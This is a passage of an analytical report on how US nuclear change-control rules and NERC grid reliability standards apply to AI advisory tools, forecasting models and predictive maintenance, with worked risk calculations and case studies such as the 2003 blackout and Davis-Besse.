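A simple example shows what this could mean for an alarm adviser. Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 2 in 100,000 per year, and one operator action, such as starting backup cooling by hand, accounts for 2% of it. The adviser sometimes gives a wrong diagnosis, and as a result operators are three times as likely to get this action wrong. If everything else stays the same, the increase is the core damage frequency, times the action's share of it, times the added multiple of the error probability:

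0.00002 × 0.02 × (3 − 1) = 0.0000008

Core damage frequency therefore rises by 8 in 10 million per year, or 4%. The NRC's explanation of the proposal refers to Regulatory Guide 1.174, an older guide to risk-based licence changes, which treats an increase of less than 1 in a million per year as very small. If the NRC used the same figure for the change rule, the adviser would pass criteria 1 and 2, even though it triples the chance of a serious mistake. A pump whose likelihood of failure tripled would exceed the NEI 96-07 yardstick.

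The risk calculation correctly treats an action that contributes 2% of a small risk as a small part of the plant's safety, but the result depends on the adviser affecting only that action. If a wrong diagnosis could spoil several actions that together account for 10% of the risk, the same calculation gives an increase of 4 in a million per year. The errors would also tend to happen together, which could make the true increase higher.

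This increase appears in the calculation only if an analyst includes it. Analysts estimate the probability of each operator error from factors such as training, time pressure and the quality of the displays. If nobody revises these estimates when the adviser is installed, the calculated core damage frequency stays at 2 in 100,000, even if the actual error rates change. The requirement that the model fully encompass the change would then seem to bar the plant from using the new route, but the plant could return to engineering judgement.

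Revising the estimate would require a large simulator experiment. If operators normally make the mistake 1 time in 100 and the adviser raises this to 3 in 100, a plant would need several hundred runs with the adviser, and as many without it, to detect the difference reliably. An adviser that halved the error probability would lower core damage frequency by 2 in 10 million per year, but its vendor would need the same kind of experiment to show this.

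### The proposal on analysis methods

The second proposed change concerns criterion 8, which currently lets a plant alter part of an analysis method only if the results are conservative or essentially the same. A plant may switch to another method only if the NRC has already approved that method for the intended use. The NRC argues that these limits discourage plants from adopting better tools, because many safety analysis reports contain old methods that newer software has surpassed.

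Under the proposal, a plant could set up a program of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. Its engineers would check that a model's code does what they intended, compare its predictions with measurements, and estimate how far wrong it could be. If the NRC approved the program for a particular method, the plant could later change that method without asking again, as long as the new version met the program's criteria. The agency would review the plant's process for testing models instead of each model. It cites similar guidance that the Food and Drug Administration published for its own field in November 2023.

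A neural network that predicts fuel limits could enter a plant's safety analysis this way. It is a good candidate because the plant produces new measurements every day that can be used to test it. An alarm adviser would usually fall outside criterion 8, because diagnosing an alarm is not a method in the safety analysis. Each plant would decide which models its program covered, so a careful company could include the adviser, but the proposal would not require it to. The fuel-limit network, which is backed by an approved daily check, could therefore be tested more thoroughly than the alarm adviser.

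The existing rule still applies because no final rule had appeared by 4 December 2026. Executive Order 14300 gave the NRC 18 months from 23 May 2025, until 23 November 2026, to finish rewriting its regulations, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. In August 2026, Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) reported that the final rule was expected in December. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists 26 February 2027 as the expected date.

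### AI that drafts the change evaluations

Companies are also starting to use AI for the paperwork the change rule requires. In *Automating 50.59s with AI (and some other Engineering tasks too)*, the slides for his September 2025 talk, Fox put the workload at roughly 100 applicability determinations and ten screenings for every full evaluation. He considered applicability and screening "deployable today". He thought full evaluations were possible but much harder, because they depend on engineering calculations, precedents at other plants and knowledge that experienced staff have never written down. He answered "maybe" when addressing whether the finished report was rigorous enough.

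Fox warned against using a general-purpose model for the job. In his example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 screened a report from the Waterford plant about a turbine valve test that staff had skipped because of a notice from the regional grid operator. The model listed four screening questions, which Fox marked as a mistake because NEI 96-07 has only two. This seems harsh, since one of those two questions covers equipment, procedures and methods together, and many plants' forms split it much as the model did. The example may better illustrate how hard it is to agree on what counts as an error in this work, which matters when measuring an AI tool's error rate.

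Nuclearn's own system splits a single applicability determination into more than 20 steps and makes at least 80 separate calls to a language model. One part of the system looks up the technical specifications, another searches the safety analysis report, and another challenges the draft, much as engineers check each other's work. A person still has to approve the result. Fox gave no error rates for the system or for human engineers, so his slides don't show which does better.

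The steps he considers ready for AI are also the ones the NRC sees least. The agency receives summaries of full evaluations but not of changes that a plant has screened out. An engineer will soon notice the extra work if a tool wrongly sends a change to evaluation, but the file for a change wrongly screened out looks like any other screening and may never be read again.

In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research organization often critical of the AI industry, objected to AI-written licensing documents. It argued that licensing makes engineers think through what could go wrong, and that the documents record that thinking. A company that generates the documents quickly may skip the thinking that makes the plant safer, and errors in fluent technical text are hard to spot. Developers see a large saving in the same practice. According to Lamb, Microsoft used the NRC's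 2024 workshop to present a system that generates licence application documents, with the aim of licensing small reactors faster.

AI Now's objection was mainly about applications for new plants, which NRC staff read closely before they issue a licence. The objection is stronger for the change rule, because in most cases no one outside the company reads the document before the change takes effect. The best answer is that much of this paperwork is routine, so an engineer who no longer has to write up 100 simple determinations has more time for the one evaluation that needs thought, provided the company doesn't also reduce the time allowed for the work.

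### Whether the existing framework is enough

The NRC's finding that its framework is generally sufficient for AI rests on an assessment that it commissioned from the Southwest Research Institute, a non-profit contractor in Texas, and published in October 2024. The institute found potential gaps in 71 of the agency's regulatory guides, according to Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*. These guides describe ways of meeting the regulations that the NRC will accept. The gaps fall into eight categories:

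- implied manual actions, where a guide takes for granted that a person will do something;
- special computations, where AI might replace an established calculation;
- testing programs before and during a plant's first start-up, which may leave out AI;
- habitability, meaning safe conditions for control room staff, when a plant runs autonomously;
- periodic testing, monitoring, surveillance and reporting;
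- software for critical applications;
- support for radiation safety;
- miscellaneous topics, namely training and human factors engineering (the design of equipment around the people who use it).

The last category is probably the most important for an advisory tool, since it concerns how people learn to use the tool and how well it fits their work. Yet the institute's four recommendations for new guidance all concerned the software itself, covering data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design in safety systems, and the testing of computations and predictions. The institute also recommended that the NRC study other agencies' work and run a pilot program on technology the industry was likely to use.

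An NRC working group then considered nine ways forward. It preferred forms of guidance, from a desk guide for staff to a single regulatory guide on AI. Its least preferred options included writing new regulations and making no changes. Dennis also acknowledged that, without guidance, applicants and NRC reviewers both struggle to tell whether an application is complete. Professional societies' existing AI standards do not readily fill the gaps either.

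The NRC's finding that its regulations are "generally sufficient" is weaker than it sounds, because the staff do not yet have settled ways of deciding whether an AI system meets them. AI Now argues that the rush to power data centres is weakening nuclear regulation, so that the 2024 finding may not hold for later rules. At the 2024 workshop, by contrast, the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute asked for a flexible framework, and others proposed "sandboxes" where companies and the NRC could work together on AI in safety-related applications.

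Both sides of this argument are mostly about AI that the NRC will review. The agency's claim is plausible for a safety-related controller that uses machine learning, because the design criteria, quality assurance rules and a licence review would all apply. The NRC usually does not review document assistants or desk-based diagnostic tools, so better guidance for reviewers would make little difference to those tools.

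### The checks that remain

The NRC can still inspect a change made without its approval. It stations inspectors at operating plants, and engineering teams visit every few years to read a sample of evaluations and screenings. If they decide that a change needed an amendment, the NRC can cite the company for a violation.

San Onofre in California shows how this can fail. Southern California Edison replaced the plant's steam generators between 2009 and 2011, largely under the change rule. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked, and engineers found that vibration had worn many others. The manufacturer's computer model had underestimated the speed of the steam. The company closed the plant for good in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that agency inspectors had missed chances to find weaknesses in the company's evaluation when they examined it in 2009. A full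 licence review might also have missed the flaw, because it was in a model that specialists trusted.

The number and experience of inspectors also matter. The NRC has been losing staff faster than normal, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the agency was losing its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows".

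The other main check is the plant's corrective action program. Appendix B requires the company to find and correct conditions that harm quality, and to determine the cause of the serious ones. If an advisory AI's wrong diagnosis leads to pump damage, staff should write a report, and investigators could trace the damage back to the AI if someone recorded what it recommended. Without that record, they may attribute the damage only to a tired engineer and a worn bearing.

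Plants already use AI in this program to sort defect reports. Fox's slides also include using it to decide whether an equipment failure counts under the maintenance rule, which requires plants to track how well their equipment performs, and to help decide whether a plant must report an event to the NRC. If the AI wrongly classed an event as not reportable and the person checking it agreed, the NRC would probably learn of the event only if an inspector came across it.

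## How grid reliability rules treat control-room software

A US grid company can put new software in its control room without anyone's permission. FERC approves the reliability standards that NERC writes and enforces, but no US body approves individual programs before use. The nuclear change rule requires a plant to at least work out whether it needs permission, but grid companies have no equivalent rule. They test the software themselves and decide when it is ready to use.

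The standards regulate software indirectly, through duties that a company must meet whatever programs it runs. The most relevant duties concern cyber security, regular assessment of the grid's condition, the quality of the data and calculations behind that assessment, and the competence of system operators. Some of these duties are a direct response to a 2003 failure of control-room software in Ohio that the operators did not notice.

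### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003 about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario lost power. The trouble started around Cleveland and Akron, where FirstEnergy ran the network. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) was FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, the organization that monitors the grid across a wide area and can direct the companies operating there.

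Two programs mattered most. FirstEnergy's alarm software told its operators when a line or generator had tripped, meaning that protective equipment had disconnected it. MISO's state estimator combined thousands of meter readings into one consistent picture of the grid. A second MISO program, contingency analysis, used that picture to calculate what would happen if any single line or generator failed. A joint US-Canadian task force reconstructed the afternoon in its final report of April 2004:

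| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator stops giving valid results |
| 13:31 | Eastlake 5, a large generator near Cleveland, shuts down |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line touches a tree and trips |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line does the same |
| 15:39 | Smaller lines around Akron begin to fail under the extra load |
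| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree and trips |
| 16:05 | The Sammis–Star line trips, and the failure spreads across the region within minutes |

MISO's problem began when a line in Indiana tripped and the state estimator did not receive its new status. While an analyst looked for the cause, he switched off the timer that ran the estimator every five minutes. He corrected the error soon after 13:00 but forgot to switch the timer back on and went to lunch. A colleague noticed at about 14:40, but by then another line had tripped and its status was missing too. The estimator returned to normal at 16:04, about two minutes before the power failure spread.

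At FirstEnergy, the computers that ran the alarm software also failed, and technical staff restarted them at 15:08. The staff did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again, and the operators did not know the alarms had stopped. When a neighbouring company phoned about a line that had briefly tripped, FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it. The task force concluded that the operators used their outdated information to discount what other people told them. At 15:42, after three major lines had tripped, an operator complained to the technical staff that people were calling about trips that never appeared on the screens.

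MISO was no better informed. When its staff called FirstEnergy at 15:36 to warn of an overload if the Hanna–Juniper line tripped, they did not know that the line had tripped four minutes earlier.

The operators had authority throughout to cut load. The investigators calculated that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line tripped could have prevented the blackout. After 15:05 the network could no longer withstand some further single failures, and the rules of the time gave the operators 30 minutes to correct that. FirstEnergy's own contingency analysis software could have shown the danger, but it ran only on request, and nobody ran it after the loss of Eastlake 5.

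Software was only part of the cause. The three major lines tripped while carrying less than their rated load because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to them. The task force also found that the company did not understand its own system well. Neither program recommended anything, but both shaped what the operators believed. While both were broken, the people with full authority to act saw no reason to do so.

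### Assessing the grid every 30 minutes

Reliability standards were voluntary in 2003 and became mandatory in 2007. Two of them, TOP-001 for the companies that operate transmission lines and IRO-008 for reliability coordinators, now require a "real-time assessment" at least once every 30 minutes. The assessment must use live data to evaluate the grid's present condition and its condition after a possible failure. A company may get the assessment from an outside service, so an AI vendor could in principle supply it.

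Two further standards, TOP-010 and IRO-018, require companies to have procedures for judging the quality of their real-time data and of the analysis in their assessments, for showing that quality to system operators, and for acting on problems. Companies must also have a monitor that alerts operators when the alarm software has failed. If these rules had applied in 2003, FirstEnergy's operators should have learned of the stalled alarms soon after 14:14. MISO would have been in violation by early afternoon unless it obtained its assessments some other way.

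The quality standards leave the criteria to each company and set no limit on how often an analysis may be wrong. They apply only to real-time work. Another standard, TOP-002, requires transmission operators to study the next day's conditions using inputs that must include load forecasts, but no standard specifies how accurate those forecasts must be.

Under PER-003, a company must also staff its real-time desks with system operators who hold the right NERC certificate. PER-005 requires the company to train them for the specific tasks they perform and to recheck their ability within six months if a task changes. An auditor could use this rule to ask about an AI tool, since a recommender that changes how operators relieve an overloaded line arguably changes the task. The company could equally argue that the tool is a new aid for the same task.

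NERC is still revising these standards, mainly to deal with new kinds of generator. In a July update, PJM (2026), which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, listed drafts of TOP-003 and FAC-011 that were going to a ballot. One aim was to include small local generators, such as rooftop solar panels, in operating studies and real-time monitoring.

### The 15-minute test

The grid's closest equivalent to the nuclear safety class is the "BES Cyber Asset", a category in NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which deal with security. Under the definition FERC approved in 2013, it is a computer or programmable device that "if rendered unavailable, degraded, or misused would, within 15 minutes", harm equipment needed for the reliable operation of the Bulk Electric System (BES), which is roughly the high-voltage network and the generators connected to it (Federal Register,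 2013). Companies may not take backups into account when classifying a device. The NRC, by contrast, exempted the Safety Parameter Display System from its strictest requirements partly because operators had other instruments.

Companies group these devices into systems and rate each group as low, medium or high impact, as FERC's *Version 5 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2013) explains. The control centres of the largest grid operators get the high rating. Each company does this itself and must review the results at least every 15 months. A tool that operators have come to depend on is therefore reviewed again, which the nuclear change rule does not guarantee.

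Two features limit what the test can do for advisory AI. The first is that its purpose is cyber security. According to NERC's *Cyber Security — BES Cyber System Categorization*, companies sort their systems to apply cyber security requirements in proportion to the harm that loss, compromise or misuse could cause. For a high-impact system, those requirements include controlling who has access, installing security patches and testing changes before they go live. But the change tests check whether a change weakens the security controls, so a program that recommends the wrong breaker could pass all of them.

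The other limitation is the test's 15-minute window, because the time measured depends on when the clock starts. In the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled 51 minutes before the first major line tripped for good. The next major line tripped 27 minutes after 15:05, when an alarm should have appeared. Both intervals are longer than 15 minutes, but companies still put their alarm software in the protected category because the same failure could cause harm in five minutes under worse conditions. The test concerns what could happen, so the result depends on which conditions the engineers consider.

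FERC had doubts about the 15-minute limit in 2013 and told NERC to survey which equipment it left out, but the idea has lasted. In *Back to the “Definitions Wars”?*, the consultant Tom Alrich writes that the team drafting standards for cloud computing based a new term on the old definition. He argues that the 15-minute concept is valid wherever the computer is.

### Four tools and the clock

A day-ahead load forecast normally falls outside the test, because a failure or error at ten in the morning does not affect the grid within the next 15 minutes. The harm comes the following evening, when the operators may no longer have their best options.

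Suppose a forecast puts tomorrow's evening peak at 60,000 megawatts and the operators schedule 63,000 megawatts of generation, leaving a reserve of 3,000. Demand turns out 4% higher than forecast, at 62,400 megawatts, which cuts the reserve to 600. If a 1,300-megawatt plant then trips, the operators are 700 megawatts short. A day earlier they could have started another power station, but if it takes 12 hours to warm up, it is now too late. Unless neighbouring grids or fast-starting generators can fill the gap, they have to cut load. A certified operator makes that decision with full authority, and it may well be the right one, but the operators have fewer options because they scheduled generation based on the low forecast.

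Flawed next-day studies contributed to a blackout on 8 September 2011, when an 11-minute disturbance cut power to about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico. Mandatory standards were already in force. FERC and NERC staff found that the companies involved had planned poorly for the next day, partly because their studies did not properly represent neighbouring networks, and had too little awareness of conditions in real time.

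**Real-time contingency analysis** is inside the category at most control centres. It usually runs on the same protected computers as the alarms and displays, and operators act on its results within minutes. It also falls under the 30-minute rule and the rules on the quality of analysis, which makes it the best-covered of the four tools. That would still be true if a company replaced part of the physics calculation with a neural network trained to imitate it, and the company would still have to write criteria for judging the network's results. Choosing test cases would be the hard part, because the network would be least reliable in unusual conditions, when operators need it most.

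**A recommender of switching actions** is harder to classify. Switching means opening or closing circuit breakers to send power along a different route, and a bad choice can overload a line in seconds. Including the recommender fits the definition better than excluding it, because the definition covers misuse and makes no exception for software whose advice a person must act on. Companies already protect alarm screens, which also only inform people. A company might still argue that the recommender harms nothing by itself, since an operator decides whether to follow it. The company makes the judgement, and an auditor may not see it for years. If the same program recommended switching for repairs planned for next week, its advice would not affect the grid soon enough to meet the test.

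**A chatbot that summarizes procedures** will nearly always fall outside the category if it runs on the office network. The CIP standards might still require the company to protect the documents it searches if they contain sensitive details about protected systems. Those protections keep the documents from leaking but don't prevent the chatbot from leaving out a step. An operator who asked it how to restore a dead substation could act on the answer in less than 15 minutes, so the company would need to consider how people use the chatbot in an emergency as well as its intended use.

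In all four cases, the requirements also depend on where the software runs. The CIP standards cover other computers on the same secure network, so a forecast that runs beside the alarm system gets much of the same protection even though it fails the 15-minute test. A company can avoid most of these requirements by moving the forecast to an outside server.

Most large language models run in the cloud, but the CIP standards were written for physical equipment that a company owns. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a paper by ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, lists the limited use of cloud services among the barriers to machine learning and suggests that NERC may need to revise its definitions. Until NERC does, keeping an AI tool out of the protected category is often the easiest way to use one at all. Vendors of nuclear software have a similar reason to stay out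 of the safety-related class.

### What NERC and ERCOT say about AI for operators

NERC gave its early views on AI in *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, an April 2024 response to the Department of Energy. It listed possible uses from demand forecasting to voltage control, but called the list preliminary and noted that the material it had reviewed included some text generated by AI. The comments focus on benefits, though NERC also committed to monitoring the risks.

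One benefit NERC expected from AI tools was that less experienced operators could do the work of senior ones, which would help an industry short of skilled staff. This benefit deserves more caution than NERC gave it, because a junior operator who needs the tool to do the job is less likely than a senior one to notice when a recommendation looks wrong. Experiments with grid operators offer some evidence on how often people catch such errors.

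NERC followed this in late 2024 with a white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations*. ERCOT cites it to support the point that many organizations are exploring AI, with adoption ranging from minimal to full integration. White papers can influence what companies regard as good practice, but they are not binding and auditors cannot enforce them.

ERCOT manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas. According to its own paper, it already uses machine learning to forecast how much energy is stored in the grid's batteries and how much power large flexible customers will draw, both of which are hard to predict. These customers can cut their use quickly, for example when prices rise. Several models each produce a forecast, and the tool averages them. The models retrain every day on the previous ten days of data, and a separate neural network adds forecasts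 for some extreme weather.

In what ERCOT presents as a typical week, the forecast for large flexible customers was off by an average of 4.8% in the morning and 16% in the evening, or about 450 megawatts. Grids with a lot of solar power often have the least spare supply in the evening. ERCOT deserves credit for publishing these figures, which most vendors don't do, but one week of data is little evidence of how accurate the forecast would be in a winter storm.

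A second tool, still in development, would look for errors in the market. ERCOT found that most odd prices came from faulty data entering the program that decides how much each generator should produce. Its existing checks follow fixed rules, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months, even in software that people use every day. These were pricing problems, so they don't show that the grid was unsafe.

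ERCOT describes future language models that would read live grid data, interpret complicated conditions and recommend emergency actions, including load shedding. Such recommendations are much closer to the operator's hardest decision than forecasts are. ERCOT acknowledges that these models lack safety guardrails, are not adapted to physical principles and have limited reliability in critical applications, but it sees promise in them as "supportive tools" with "expert oversight". It does not explain what the oversight would involve, such as whether an operator would have to check a recommendation against another source, or how much time the operator would have to do so.

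ERCOT also observes that a new application may draw on data not previously considered sensitive. If operators use that data for critical decisions, its security and redundancy may need to change. ERCOT thus accepts that protection may depend on how people use data, even when the data itself is the same. The paper does not extend this reasoning to the model that interprets the data, though that would be a small step.

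### What regulators have done since

In 2026, FERC and NERC have dealt with AI mostly as a consumer of electricity. NERC issued its highest level of alert in May, with seven actions for companies to take, after large computing loads had dropped off the grid or caused power swings within seconds. According to a May update by PJM (2026), these events left "little or no room for real-time responses". In July, FERC directed NERC to file mandatory standards for data centres and other computing loads, according to Patel's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026). These measures don't cover the advice AI gives to operators.

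The software rules have also changed to let companies use more modern computing. In March, FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 revised CIP standards for virtual machines, which let one physical computer do the work of several. On the same day, FERC (2026) approved a new definition of "control center" to help companies identify which sites need the most protection. The revised standards take effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). Virtualization should make it easier to run an AI model on a company's own protected computers, but the law firm Morgan Lewis warns in *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) that companies will need quite different documents to prove compliance.

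Training has dealt with the subject more directly. Texas RE (2026), the regional body that audits grid companies in Texas, held a talk in March on examples of AI in grid operations and ways to reduce the risks. By then, neither NERC nor FERC had issued a mandatory standard specifically for AI advice in control rooms, and the orders of the spring and summer did not include one. *AI in the Control Room*, from the training company HSI, argues that the CIP standards did not anticipate models that keep learning, and that companies need to decide who approves a model, how they check its accuracy and how they track updates. HSI sells courses to these companies, but the questions are sensible, and ERCOT's daily retraining shows why tracking updates matters.

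### The case that existing rules are enough

Grid companies can reasonably say that this arrangement is stricter than it looks. FERC can fine companies more than a million dollars a day for each violation of the standards. NERC reported over 1,800 registered companies and over 100 standards in its 2024 comments. The main duty is to keep the grid within its limits. A company that overloads a line because its AI was wrong breaks the same rule as one that does so through carelessness, and it can't shift the blame to a vendor.

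This gives companies a strong reason to test their tools and leaves them free to choose how. Advance licensing would work poorly for a forecasting model that retrains every morning, because the approved version would be out of date by the next day. Operators could also miss out on a better forecast while they waited for approval. Anyone can compare a load forecast with the actual load a day later, which is a stricter test than most regulatory reviews.

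The case also rests on the operator's authority. A certified system operator may reject any recommendation and cut load without approval from a manager or a computer. In response to the 2003 blackout, the standards require tools that support this authority through regular assessments, visible indications of data quality, and alarms that warn when other alarms have failed.

These arguments are convincing for forecasts and for software that stops working, but weaker for a recommender that runs normally and is occasionally wrong. A failed alarm processor now triggers a warning, but no monitor can flag a fluent explanation that has missed the real problem. The operator's authority helps only if something prompts the operator to use it. Companies also have the least incentive to test for rare emergencies, because the tool may perform well for years before one happens.

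Regional auditors visit the main grid operators about every three years. They can use logs to confirm that an assessment took place every 30 minutes, but no standard specifically requires a record of what an AI tool recommended or whether the operator changed a decision because of it. After a serious disturbance, investigators could reconstruct the power flows to the second but might still have to rely on operators' memories to learn how much the tool influenced them.

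For local utilities, scrutiny comes mainly from the states. New York has audited how its utilities use AI and identified a risk in their "growing dependency" on it, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The 15-minute test does not cover such dependency when its effects arrive slowly, but a state auditor can examine it without first deciding whether the software is a BES Cyber Asset.

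## Predictive maintenance as a safety decision

Predictive maintenance helps settle which equipment in a nuclear plant is ready over months or years, much as a load forecast helps settle which generators are ready the next evening. It uses data about the condition of equipment to judge when staff should test, open, repair or replace it. Traditionally, staff do this work on a fixed schedule, for example by calibrating an instrument at every refuelling outage or replacing a part after a set number of years, whatever its condition. *Continuous-Time Markov Chain Model for Risk-Informed Predictive Maintenance and Cost Benefit Analysis*, a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, describes the result as a "costly, labor-centric business model".

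### From sensor readings to a recommendation

Sensors on a pump or motor record data such as vibration, temperature and pressure, and software compares the readings with what a healthy machine would show under the same conditions. *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers* (Iyengar, 2026) describes models of normal behaviour that range from simple thresholds to machine learning and "digital twins", which are virtual copies of a component or system updated with live data. Machine-learning models often train on data from normal operation because any one plant has too few failures to learn from. An NRC report describes how one such model could support required equipment tests by alerting staff to unusual readings.

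Suppose a pump bearing normally runs at 120°F in winter and 140°F in summer, and the control room alarm sounds at 180°F. A reading of 140°F in January would not trigger the alarm, but a model that accounts for the water temperature would predict 120°F and detect the difference.

Small differences are always present, so the software needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. A common one is the sequential probability ratio test. After each reading, the software calculates how much more likely the readings so far would be if the machine had a fault of a given size than if it were healthy. It raises an alarm when this ratio passes an upper limit and starts again when the ratio falls below a lower one. Engineers set the limits from the error rates they will accept. With a false alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%, the upper limit is 0.90/0.01, or 90 to 1. Detecting a fault that shifts the readings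 by one standard deviation of the normal noise then takes about eight independent readings on average. These error rates apply only to faults that change the sensor readings, so the test cannot detect a crack that leaves them unchanged.

Some tools also suggest a cause or estimate how long the part will last. Jacob Farber of Idaho National Laboratory, who spoke at the same NRC meeting as Iyengar, presented a method that fits a probability curve to failure times and combines it with repair costs and the risk of losing output.

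The estimate of remaining life can sound more reassuring than it is. Suppose a model gives a bearing a median remaining life of 18 months, and the next outage is 12 months away. If the failure times follow a Weibull curve with a shape of 2, a common assumption for parts that wear out, the chance of failure before the outage is:

1 − exp(−ln 2 × (12/18)²) = 27%

Waiting might be sensible for a bearing in a pump with a spare, but reckless for one in an emergency pump. A tool that reports only "18 months" omits the number the planner most needs.

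### What early warning can catch

Predictive maintenance has benefits, including for safety. The supplier Curtiss-Wright told the meeting about a power plant where a bearing's oil temperature had risen by about 20°F. The supplier's monitoring staff asked the plant to check the cooling. The control system showed one of the oil pumps as running, but it had tripped shortly after starting and had given no alarm. Staff started the other pump and the temperature fell. A conventional alarm would probably have sounded much later, when the bearing was closer to damage.

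Metroscope, another supplier, described a plant that was missing 6 megawatts of output after a start-up. Its software attributed the loss to a leaking steam drain but could not identify which one. A second model, which tracked valve positions during start-ups, identified three drain valves that had stayed open. Operators closed the leak and recovered the output. Both companies chose these cases to promote their products, so the cases show that monitoring can work but not how often it does.

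Better information also means that staff open fewer machines that are working properly, which reduces the risk of faults caused by maintenance. During the Three Mile Island accident, closed valves blocked the emergency feedwater for the first eight minutes, and staff may have left them shut after a test two days earlier.

### Leaving a component closed

Staff find out whether a model was right to recommend opening a pump when they look inside, but if it wrongly recommends leaving the pump alone, the mistake stays hidden until the next test or until the pump fails. An emergency pump that normally stands idle may fail during an accident. A planner who accepts a recommendation to wait is therefore making a safety decision, even though nothing in the plant changes.

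People at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio made such a decision without AI. In 2001 the NRC asked reactor owners to look for cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, and its staff wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect by the end of the year. The company argued, partly from risk calculations, that Davis-Besse could wait until its refuelling outage in spring 2002. The NRC agreed to a delay until February. When workers examined the lid, they found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through more than six inches of steel, leaving a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the reactor's pressure.

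For years, rust and boric acid kept clogging the filters of an air monitor, and staff changed the filters more often instead of finding the leak. A model that tracked filter changes might have caught the problem, but one that monitored other sensors might have given the company another argument for waiting.

### The arithmetic of longer test intervals

A standby pump can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and staff test it every T hours and repair it at once if it has failed. The chance of a failure between two tests is about λT. The failure is equally likely to happen at any point in the interval, so on average it stays hidden for T/2 hours. The pump is therefore unavailable about λT/2 of the time.

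If λ is 1 in 100,000 per hour, unavailability is about 1.1% with quarterly tests (T = 2,190 hours) and about 4.4% with yearly tests (T = 8,760 hours). The formula is an approximation for small λT, and the exact yearly figure is 4.3%.

Suppose monitoring catches a share c of the failures as soon as they happen, and staff repair them immediately. Only the other failures stay hidden, so the unavailability becomes (1 − c)λT/2.

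| Test interval | Share of failures caught at once | Average unavailability |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | None | 1.1% |
| Yearly | None | 4.4% |
| Yearly | 50% | 2.2% |
| Yearly | 75% | 1.1% |
| Yearly | 90% | 0.4% |

If a pump is tested yearly instead of quarterly, monitoring must detect 75% of failures immediately to keep the pump's unavailability the same. If it detects 50%, unavailability doubles. If it detects 90%, unavailability falls, and staff run three fewer tests each year.

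Many emergency systems have two pumps, either of which would be enough. If the pumps fail independently, doubling the unavailability of each makes it four times as likely that both are unavailable at once. The increase could be larger, because a model that misses a certain kind of fault in one pump would probably miss it in the other.

The 75% requirement falls if testing itself makes the pump unavailable. If each test takes the pump out of service for eight hours, quarterly testing adds about 0.37 percentage points to its unavailability and yearly testing about 0.09, so the monitor needs to catch only about 69% of failures. The requirement would fall further if tests sometimes left the pump damaged or its valves in the wrong position.

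The requirement rises further because staff have to act on the alerts. A monitor that detects 80% of failures effectively covers 72% if the plant responds promptly to nine alerts in ten. Curtiss-Wright's slides list poor communication, lack of follow-up and lack of time among the problems in its own monitoring work, and Metroscope's slides list "alert noise".

Standby equipment is also hard to monitor, because vibration and bearing temperature reveal little when a pump is not turning. Some faults, such as a low oil level or a lost power supply, show up in an idle machine, but a worn impeller does not. For many pumps, the sensors collect their most useful data during the quarterly test, so a plant that tests once a year also collects a quarter as much of that data for its model.

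Showing that a monitor catches 75% of failures would take a long time. A pump with this failure rate fails about once in 11 years, so a company that pooled data from 100 such pumps would wait more than two years to see 20 failures. If the monitor had caught 15 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate would run from about 51% to 91%. At 51%, testing yearly instead of quarterly would nearly double the pump's unavailability, while at 91% it would reduce it.

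### Tests that the licence fixes

A plant cannot lengthen a test interval on its own if its technical specifications set the interval. The NRC must approve either the change itself or a program that governs such changes.

The best-documented example of replacing scheduled work with monitoring is the calibration of pressure transmitters, which convert pressure into an electrical signal. Plants use them to measure pressure, water level and flow, and their signals can trigger an automatic shutdown. If a transmitter's readings drift, the shutdown might come too late, so staff calibrate transmitters at set intervals, typically during refuelling outages.

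Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS), an engineering company, developed a way to identify the transmitters that need calibration. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Online monitoring technology to extend calibration intervals of nuclear plant pressure transmitters*, the method averages readings from redundant sensors and identifies any sensor that has moved too far from the average. Suppose four transmitters on the same system read 2,235, 2,236, 2,234 and 2,247 pounds per square inch. The fourth is 9 above the average of 2,238. If the limit were 6, staff would check the fourth transmitter and could leave the others alone.

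The idea took two decades to come into use. The NRC approved online monitoring for this purpose in 2000 with fourteen conditions, some of which the industry found too restrictive and expensive, according to a Department of Energy project summary. The department's *Optimization of Calibration Intervals of Nuclear Plant Pressure Transmitters* (2023) reports that the NRC approved the AMS method in August 2021 and that the department sponsored the work.

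The *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which preceded the approval, contains the reviewers' questions and lists 35 ways transmitters fail. Drift monitoring could identify 31 of them. The other four involve changes in the fluid inside the transmitter or blocked holes that slow its response, and ordinary calibration does not check for those either.

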